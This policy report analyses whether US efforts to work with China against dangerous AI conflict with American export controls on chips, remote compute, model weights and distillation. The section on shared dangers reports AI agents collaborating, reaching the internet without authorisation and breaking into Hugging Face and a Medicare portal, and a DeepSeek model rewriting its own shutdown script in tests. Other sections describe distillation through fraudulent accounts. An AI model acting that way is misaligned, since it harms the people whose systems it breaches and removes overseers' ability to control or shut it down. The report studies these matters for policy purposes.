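# Can the United States work with China to stop the spread of dangerous AI while aiming export controls at China?

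## What do non-proliferation and counter-proliferation mean for AI?

The United States wants China's help in keeping dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) away from terrorists, criminals and others who act without any government's authority. It also uses export controls to keep advanced AI chips and computing power from China itself. Export controls are legal rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence to do so.

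Events on 19 November 2026 illustrate both policies. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence. The White House now prefers that word to "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on the change. On the day of the meeting, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres outside China.

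So the United States was discussing the dangers of AI with China while tightening limits on China's access to it. These policies may undermine each other, or they may be compatible, just as two mining companies can compete for contracts and still agree to lock up their dynamite. The answer depends largely on what each policy is for. Their usual names, non-proliferation and counter-proliferation, come from weapons policy, where officials use them loosely.

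### Two terms from weapons policy

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of the means to make them, to states and groups that lack them. Non-proliferation policy tries to prevent that spread, mostly through rules that many countries accept. The best-known example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that the treaty restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty while they aimed missiles at each other, because neither stood to gain from many more states acquiring nuclear weapons.

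Counter-proliferation usually starts from a particular suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025) dates the Pentagon's use of the term to the 1990s. It lists tools including intelligence work, cyber operations, special forces, the interception of shipments, and military force when officials judge that diplomacy or sanctions have failed. The American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 are one example of such force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009) distinguished non-proliferation, which impedes access to weapons and the technology behind them, from counter-proliferation, which defeats the threat or use of weapons. The 2014 edition, *Joint Publication 3-40*, dropped the two as formal pillars of military doctrine.

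The official boundary between non-proliferation and counter-proliferation is awkward for AI. The Congressional Research Service puts sanctions and export control arrangements under non-proliferation. Belfield likewise describes the American chip controls as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, and adds that their main aim is to limit what adversaries, particularly China, can buy or build. On that usage, working with China to stop the spread of dangerous AI and aiming export controls at China are both non-proliferation, which makes it hard even to ask whether the two policies conflict.

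In this report, non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders through rules that the existing holders share. Counter-proliferation targeting means measures to deny a capability to a named country, firm or network, in this case US controls on China. It excludes the raids, air strikes and seizures at sea that the official sense of counter-proliferation includes. Under non-proliferation, China is one of the holders and helps to keep others out, whereas counter-proliferation targeting aims to keep China itself out.

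### What can spread, and how it differs from uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper that adapts Cold War security thinking to AI, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison is a useful starting point, but it fits some parts of AI much better than others.

Non-proliferation fits AI chips best. These processors do many simple calculations side by side, and developers link thousands of them together to train a model. The computing power they provide is called compute. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 took four years earlier. The chips for training on that scale need buildings and power stations, which are hard to hide.

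In some respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that the main nuclear exporters restrict. Many steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, all in the United States or in places friendly to it (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). Chips also become outdated, because a new generation arrives every year or two, so a buyer who loses access falls behind. Uranium-235 can be stored for far longer, since its half-life is about 700 million years.

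In other respects, AI chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Almost everyone who buys them wants them for ordinary business, and the trade is far too large and lucrative to handle like a trade in bomb material. Uranium is useless to someone who doesn't physically have it, but a company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet. This remote access leaves customs officers nothing to inspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives remote access as the reason for the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

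The whole argument from chips also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that better AI will keep requiring more compute. If clever methods replace raw computing power, or if developers learn to train large models on scattered small clusters, controlling chips will give less control over AI.

Inspectors can detect stolen uranium by weighing what is left, but a thief can copy a trained AI model and leave the original in place. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then contain what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. It calls security against the most capable states implausible because achieving it could take years of extreme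 effort and drive away foreign talent.

Often no one needs to steal a model's weights, because some developers publish them for anyone to download. Developers have good reasons to release these open-weight models, since outsiders can examine them, adapt them to their own work and run them without paying or asking permission. But published weights can't be taken back, and once thousands of people have them, a government ban on further copies would change very little. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* compares releasing a dangerous model to publishing a bioweapons "cookbook".

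US export law has barely touched model weights, open or closed. In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a control on the weights of some advanced models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it covered only closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. BIS never enforced the framework. The November 2026 rule removed the legal category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

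The research ideas and practical tricks that make training work also spread. Researchers take this know-how with them when they move, and *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can spread in the same way, but nobody can build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, which are scarce. Chips are a similar barrier for AI, but only to somebody who wants to train a large model from scratch.

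The last thing that can spread is access to a running model. Most people who use AI never hold the model's weights; they send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can train the model to decline dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, check who the customers are and close accounts. A uranium seller has far less control over the material after delivery. The filters sometimes fail, although *Superintelligence Strategy* cites systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through.

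A company with access to a model can also use distillation to gain a lasting copy of its abilities. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond the same way, without ever seeing the original weights. The company still needs chips for the training, but it avoids much of the expensive research and doesn't have to reproduce the original's safeguards. A ban on distillation is hard to enforce because, to the developer, the questions can look like ordinary heavy use by a customer.

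### Three different targets

People who say that the United States should keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands may mean any of three groups. American law does little to separate them. The statute behind the export controls, quoted in Cremean (2025), *AI Export Controls*, groups military and terrorist uses together when it defines a dual-use item as one with civilian uses and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications".

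Non-state actors are the least controversial target. These are terrorist groups, criminal networks and individuals who act without a government's authority. The fear is that a capable model could help them make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Beijing has its own reasons to worry about this. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). How far Washington would go is less clear. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI regulation in Shenzhen. That leaves room for an understanding between the two governments, but not much for a treaty.

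Chinese military users are a second target. In a 2024 rule on data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that foreign adversaries seek advanced chips to build AI models that further their military capabilities. China is unlikely to help keep chips from its own military, but it might tolerate the controls, as rival powers generally tolerate each other's refusal to sell them weapons.

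Controls can also target China's AI industry as a whole, including companies that sell chatbots and office software. The November rule applies to much of that industry. According to the summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule covers data centres abroad that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much compute is supplied, whether or not the customer has links to any army. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products and videos, because BIS does not see the same threat in them. Morrison Foerster describes the wider effort since 2022 as an attempt to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for advanced AI, for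 both military and civilian purposes.

BIS can reasonably defend this breadth. A chip does the same arithmetic for a bank as for a missile designer, and a general-purpose model trained for customer service may do staff work for an army a month later. If outsiders can't tell military use from civilian use, a rule that bars only military users may not stop anyone. But this breadth also means that a control that began with the Chinese army ends up covering a large part of the Chinese economy, and Beijing will judge the control by its scope.

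### One shipment of chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys AI chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. Under the November rule, which names Singapore among five countries with a raised risk of diversion, an exporter needs a licence to sell such a company several thousand chips, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Officials reviewing the application will want to know who owns the buyer, where the chips will be kept and who will use them.

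Officials reviewing an application to export chips might discover that the buyer is a front for a criminal network, or that the chips will go on to a Chinese military laboratory. They might also find that the buyer is an honest data centre whose biggest customer is a Chinese software company that wants to train a chatbot over the internet. A single licence requirement lets them refuse in all three cases. This makes export controls attractive to a government with several worries at once, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell which worry is behind a given refusal.

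The three cases differ in what would change the officials' minds. If criminals were the only concern, the Chinese software company could have its compute once it showed that it had good security and checked its customers carefully. If the army were the concern, the company would need to give a believable assurance about end use. If the purpose is to hold back China's AI industry, nothing the company does will help, because the rule is meant to prevent its success.

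Chip controls are also an odd tool against non-state actors. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than almost any company can afford, so a terrorist group would not buy the chips for one. It would more likely download an open-weight model, steal a closed one or trick a public one into helping. *Superintelligence Strategy* maintains that limits on compute substantially restrict such groups, which is plausible for anyone who wants to run many copies of a model at once. But the Singapore licence does almost nothing to stop a small group with one downloaded model and a modest number of chips. The strongest reason to control large shipments of chips concerns states and big companies, regardless of which reason comes first in the official justification.

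### What kind of conflict?

The claim that the two policies conflict can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

1. It can be a conflict of aims: the United States can have what it wants from one policy only by giving up what it wants from the other. The risk is greatest if the target is China's AI industry, since the controls then succeed to the extent that China falls behind, while a set of shared rules needs China to see some benefit in the arrangement. Even so, it is possible to want a rival to be weaker and also to want it to guard what it has.
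2. It can be a conflict of instruments. Here the aims are compatible, but the same tool has to serve both and does one job at the expense of the other. A system that reports where chips are could reassure both governments that no criminal group has them. If American officials also use its data to find and cut off Chinese buyers, China has a good reason to keep its chips out of the system.
3. It can be a conflict of trust. Aims and tools might both be compatible, and each government might still doubt the other's account of them. Beijing may take an American safety proposal for one more way to slow China down, and Washington may suspect that China comes to safety talks to get the chip controls lifted.

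One way to tell conflicts of trust, instruments and aims apart is to imagine that each government could read the other's mind. A conflict of trust would disappear at once. A conflict of instruments would remain until somebody built separate tools, or put limits on the shared one that both sides could check. A conflict of aims would end only if Washington or Beijing changed what it wants.

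## What does the United States keep from China, and does it work?

The American controls on AI chips date from October 2022. Officials have rewritten them about once a year since then, and their stated reasons have changed too. Whether the controls conflict with asking for China's help depends on which reasons shape the rules and how much the controls keep from China in practice.

### How the controls work

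BIS decides which chips to control by giving each one a score called total processing performance. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip from 2020, does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,000, just above the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's H200 scores about 16,000, and its B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, about 36,000.

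Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the threshold to China. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the application unless the exporter can show why the case is special, while case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the list of controlled chips.

Exporters also have to check who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. In October 2023 it added two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. For the most advanced chips, the location of the buyer's headquarters also matters, so a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary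 counts as Chinese. American officials sometimes visit buyers to check what they do with the goods. When BIS issued the first chip controls, it warned that governments that block these visits can expect tighter restrictions on their companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. An ordinary export law would not reach them, but the foreign direct product rule does. It puts a foreign-made chip under American jurisdiction if the manufacturer used certain American software, technology or equipment to make it, as every leading chip factory does. A Taiwanese factory therefore needs the US government's permission to deliver chips it makes for any of the 13 listed Chinese entities. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made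 goods and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

### Four years of changing reasons

The October 2022 rules covered chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. BIS justified them by citing weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance, which makes Chinese military users the official target. But a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, a goal that concerns China's whole technology industry.

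Nvidia soon got around the first threshold by selling China chips with slower connections. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also began to count performance per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers could not assemble many small chips instead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave China's military modernisation as the reason. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models.

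The diffusion rule of January 2025 was much broader. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, exempted close allies, and limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 top chips each over three years. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's declared aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while rewarding buyers that accepted security conditions. This language was closer to non-proliferation than that of any other chip rule, and "malicious actors" could include terrorists. In practice, the caps mostly addressed the worry that China would benefit from chips sold to third countries.

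In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and from American partners. The rule had also contained the worldwide licensing provisions that covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so exporters could now argue that those provisions had lapsed. Officials took a year to deal with this. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were located. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

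Policy on direct sales to China was even less steady. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which was a military concern. In July the administration reversed itself. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Lutnick's reason fits none of the three targets, because keeping Chinese developers dependent means selling them chips rather than withholding them.

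Then in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It moved chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers the H200 but not the B200.

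According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of each batch. A maker can ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient has to show how it will secure the chips and screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Most of these conditions seem intended to keep the chips from military users while letting commercial users buy them. A government determined to hold back China's entire AI industry would be unlikely to sell it a chip three times as fast as the one it banned in 2022, although the cap on shipments does give American buyers priority.

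### The November 2026 rule

By late 2026 a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s under all those conditions, or rent Blackwells abroad with almost none. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The customer received only the results of a calculation, and the chips stayed where they were.

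ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, according to Morales (2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Spring supplied 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that provided the chips. Hess (2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*) reported that in early November Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking for similar arrangements with European providers.

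Under the new rule, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a country, must get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

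Compute counts as significant above a total score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s or 330 B200s reach that level, and ByteDance's chips in Norway total roughly six times that. The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. Chips with a combined score of 12 million, running at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would need a little over two years to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can still rent enough compute to fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of customers.

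The limit on chips applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A customer could therefore rent 300 B200s at each of several unconnected sites without exceeding it. This would work well for answering users' questions, which computers can handle separately, but poorly for a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data.

The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, a data centre in Norway that bought its chips to serve a local bank needs a licence when it lets a Chinese company take over the contract. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions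 and a lower standing in the American export system.

A separate licence requirement covers exports to the five countries with a raised risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), even when the exporter knows of no Chinese customer.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems may be difficult to enforce. It might cover ByteDance's chips in Norway if the company used them to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would not cover them if the company used them to train a language model. A data centre operator may struggle to tell the two uses apart.

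The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft" among the dangers that justify the rule, and most of these concern the Chinese state. But it says the restrictions are meant more broadly to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. The rule fits China's AI industry as a target better than any earlier chip rule did. BIS also noted in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS normally produces export rules itself.

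### What Congress wants to add

Many members of Congress think the administration has been too lenient. Scissors and Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

In July 2026 legislators moved to attach three bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of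 the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the three bills join the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval they needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

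A legal ban would change less in the short run than it seems, because BIS already refuses to license Blackwells for China. Its main effect would be to stop the president from trading Blackwells away in a negotiation. Supporters usually cite military danger. For example, an amendment filed in June 2026 with the House Rules Committee (2026) asks Congress to find that AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power".

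### Keeping the models themselves from China

American developers can also choose not to serve Chinese users. In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. No Chinese institution took part, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

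Caution was reasonable because a tool that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. But excluding China has a drawback for a policy of non-proliferation. Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and the same criminals could attack both. A Chinese official could reasonably see Glasswing as protection against a shared danger, with only China excluded.

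Two months later, the US government intervened far more bluntly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer on 12 June 2026 after it received an export control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals. The law firm considers this an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models, and it advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Americans probably lost access too because few online services know their customers' citizenship.

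The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Chinese weapons engineer, so it matched none of the three targets well. It was also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing position, summarised by Wiley, that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. The episode showed that Washington can cut off access to a running model within hours, even though its rules on model weights never came into force.

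Washington has no comparable way to shut off distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts, such as identical requests and shared payment methods.

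Training Chinese models on the output of American ones seems to be common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried the report, presents the practice partly as a response to the chip controls. A company short of compute has more reason to copy another company's results.

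The clearest accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his view that this broke both export rules and the American developers' terms of service. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

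The part about Thailand shows how uncertain the law was before November. A Chinese-headquartered company needed a licence to buy GB300s abroad but, under BIS's old advice, not to rent time on them. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable". The legal tools against distillation are weaker still, because terms of service are a contract, which an American company will find hard to enforce against a customer in Beijing who used a false name. In practice, the main defence is for developers to find and close the accounts.

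### What the controls have achieved

China has much less AI compute than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used public information on 500 large AI computing systems and found that about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about their systems, so the true gap could be smaller. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies, so some of the gap would exist without export controls.

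The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls are constraining them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot could in principle have used Chinese chips. Instead it arranged to pay $150 million for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, then dropped the deal within days of the November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot probably would not have agreed to pay so much if it could easily have used Chinese chips instead.

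Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The sources' motives are unclear, and the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the threshold in the November rule does not impose.

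Even if the forecast is right, Moonshot might fall only three months further behind on average, rather than six. Suppose that each new Kimi model is *L* months behind the best American model at release, and that American models improve steadily. If releases are *T* months apart, Moonshot's newest model is on average *L* + *T*/2 months behind, so stretching *T* from 6 to 12 adds three months. The gap would grow more if less compute also made each new model worse.

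In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the American lead in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*. It combined the results of many tests into a single scale and measured how long Chinese models took to reach each level that American ones had reached. The delay averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any that American companies keep private. Distillation may also inflate the Chinese results, since a copied model can do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work.

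The size of the American lead does not show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Yu (2026) noted in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention because it came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little compute. That result could suggest that the controls failed. But if Kratsios is right, Moonshot needed banned chips and an American model to achieve it, which could suggest that the controls work.

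The number of chips smuggled into China is just as uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mainly because outsiders can see so little of the smuggling. Prosecutors have uncovered only a small part of it. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, perhaps five thousand chips. Members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

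Some of the largest known leaks were probably lawful, although smuggling gets most of the attention. Nscale disclosed ByteDance's chips in Norway in its filing for a US share sale, which suggests that the arrangement was legal. Washington closed that route with a rule in November. A new licence requirement will do much less about smuggled chips, which inspectors and prosecutors have to deal with, or about distilled models, which are a problem for the developers' own security teams.

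## What would a shared AI non-proliferation regime require?

A shared regime, with rules that both countries follow, would oblige China to keep dangerous AI away from others, which American export controls do not. China would join only if it expected the regime to make it safer, so the case for one starts with dangers that both governments face.

### The dangers in common

The fullest version of that case is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It treats rival governments and terrorists as different problems. Threats can deter a government because it has data centres and power stations to lose. The paper predicts that the big powers will deter each other, because each could sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed about to produce a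 decisive advantage. Terrorists are less predictable, so the paper recommends denying them access to dangerous AI.

On this view, the United States can tolerate a China that has powerful AI, but neither country can tolerate a terrorist group that has an AI with the skills of an expert virologist running on a laptop. The paper rejects a crash programme to make America the only country with superintelligence, since China would notice the effort and act to stop it.

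So far, the best evidence of a shared threat comes from cybercrime. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

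These criminals threaten China too. But Washington accuses the Chinese state of hacking American infrastructure, so the two governments could hardly cooperate against cyberattacks in general. They would have to limit their cooperation to stopping criminals and terrorists while still guarding against each other.

AI agents can also do harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that an internal research model was the main driver, and that agents had collaborated and reached the internet without authorisation (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached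 an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Chinese models may be no easier to control. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Misbehaviour in a test is much less serious than a real break-in. But an agent that escapes its developer's control can reach computers in another country within seconds, so each government has a reason to care how carefully the other country's companies test their models.

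The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Chan considers them a particularly worrying form of AI misuse. He bases this on what AI tools could help an untrained person do, not on any attack so far. But a government that waits for an attack before acting might face an epidemic.

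### Would China copy American chip security?

*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that if the United States guards AI chips as closely as enriched uranium, it may encourage China to do the same. The paper's precedent is the American programme that helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States helped its old rival because it did not want anyone else to get that material.

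But the programme accepted that Russia would remain a nuclear power, whereas the United States tries to limit how many advanced chips China has. The paper's own example of enforcement, the Singapore facility, involves chips bound for China, and the inspections, cameras and penalties it proposes would stop criminals and Chinese companies alike. The paper also criticises people who would sell chips to whoever can pay, "including adversaries". So the paper's distinction between terrorists and powerful states, clear in the chapter on deterrence, is hard to find in the chapter on chips.

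To copy the Americans, China could guard its data centres and keep a register of the chips in them. It already has reasons to do so, since chips are scarce there and worth stealing. It could also stop Chinese companies from supplying chips to armed groups.

Sharing the register with Washington would be much harder, because the register would include smuggled Nvidia chips and help American investigators find the smugglers. China may therefore guard its chips well, but mostly for its own reasons, and American officials might never see the records.

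### What each country would have to do

A regime could require a good deal of both countries even without a shared chip register. Securing model weights should be the easiest part to agree on, since every developer gains from preventing theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends fairly ordinary measures, such as limiting access to the weights to staff who need it and vetting employees more carefully. It also recommends that governments warn companies about hackers' tactics. Better security would sometimes keep each country's spies out of the other's companies, so both governments would gather slightly less intelligence.

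Testing before release would be harder to coordinate. The paper calls for governments to test whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The same secrecy makes the tests hard to share, since a thorough set of questions about making pathogens would itself help a terrorist. The United States and China could agree on what counts as a failure and tell each other which models failed, without sharing their questions. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, propose a similar but looser arrangement of nonbinding guidelines with shared definitions of high-risk uses.

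Developers would also have to check their customers. A virologist with a real laboratory could get help that an anonymous account could not, and a company could close the account of anyone who kept trying to bypass the safeguards. These checks work badly if only one country requires them, because someone an American company turns away can try a Chinese one. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and suggests that the two countries share limited information about people who try to misuse AI, including what they asked for and how they behaved.

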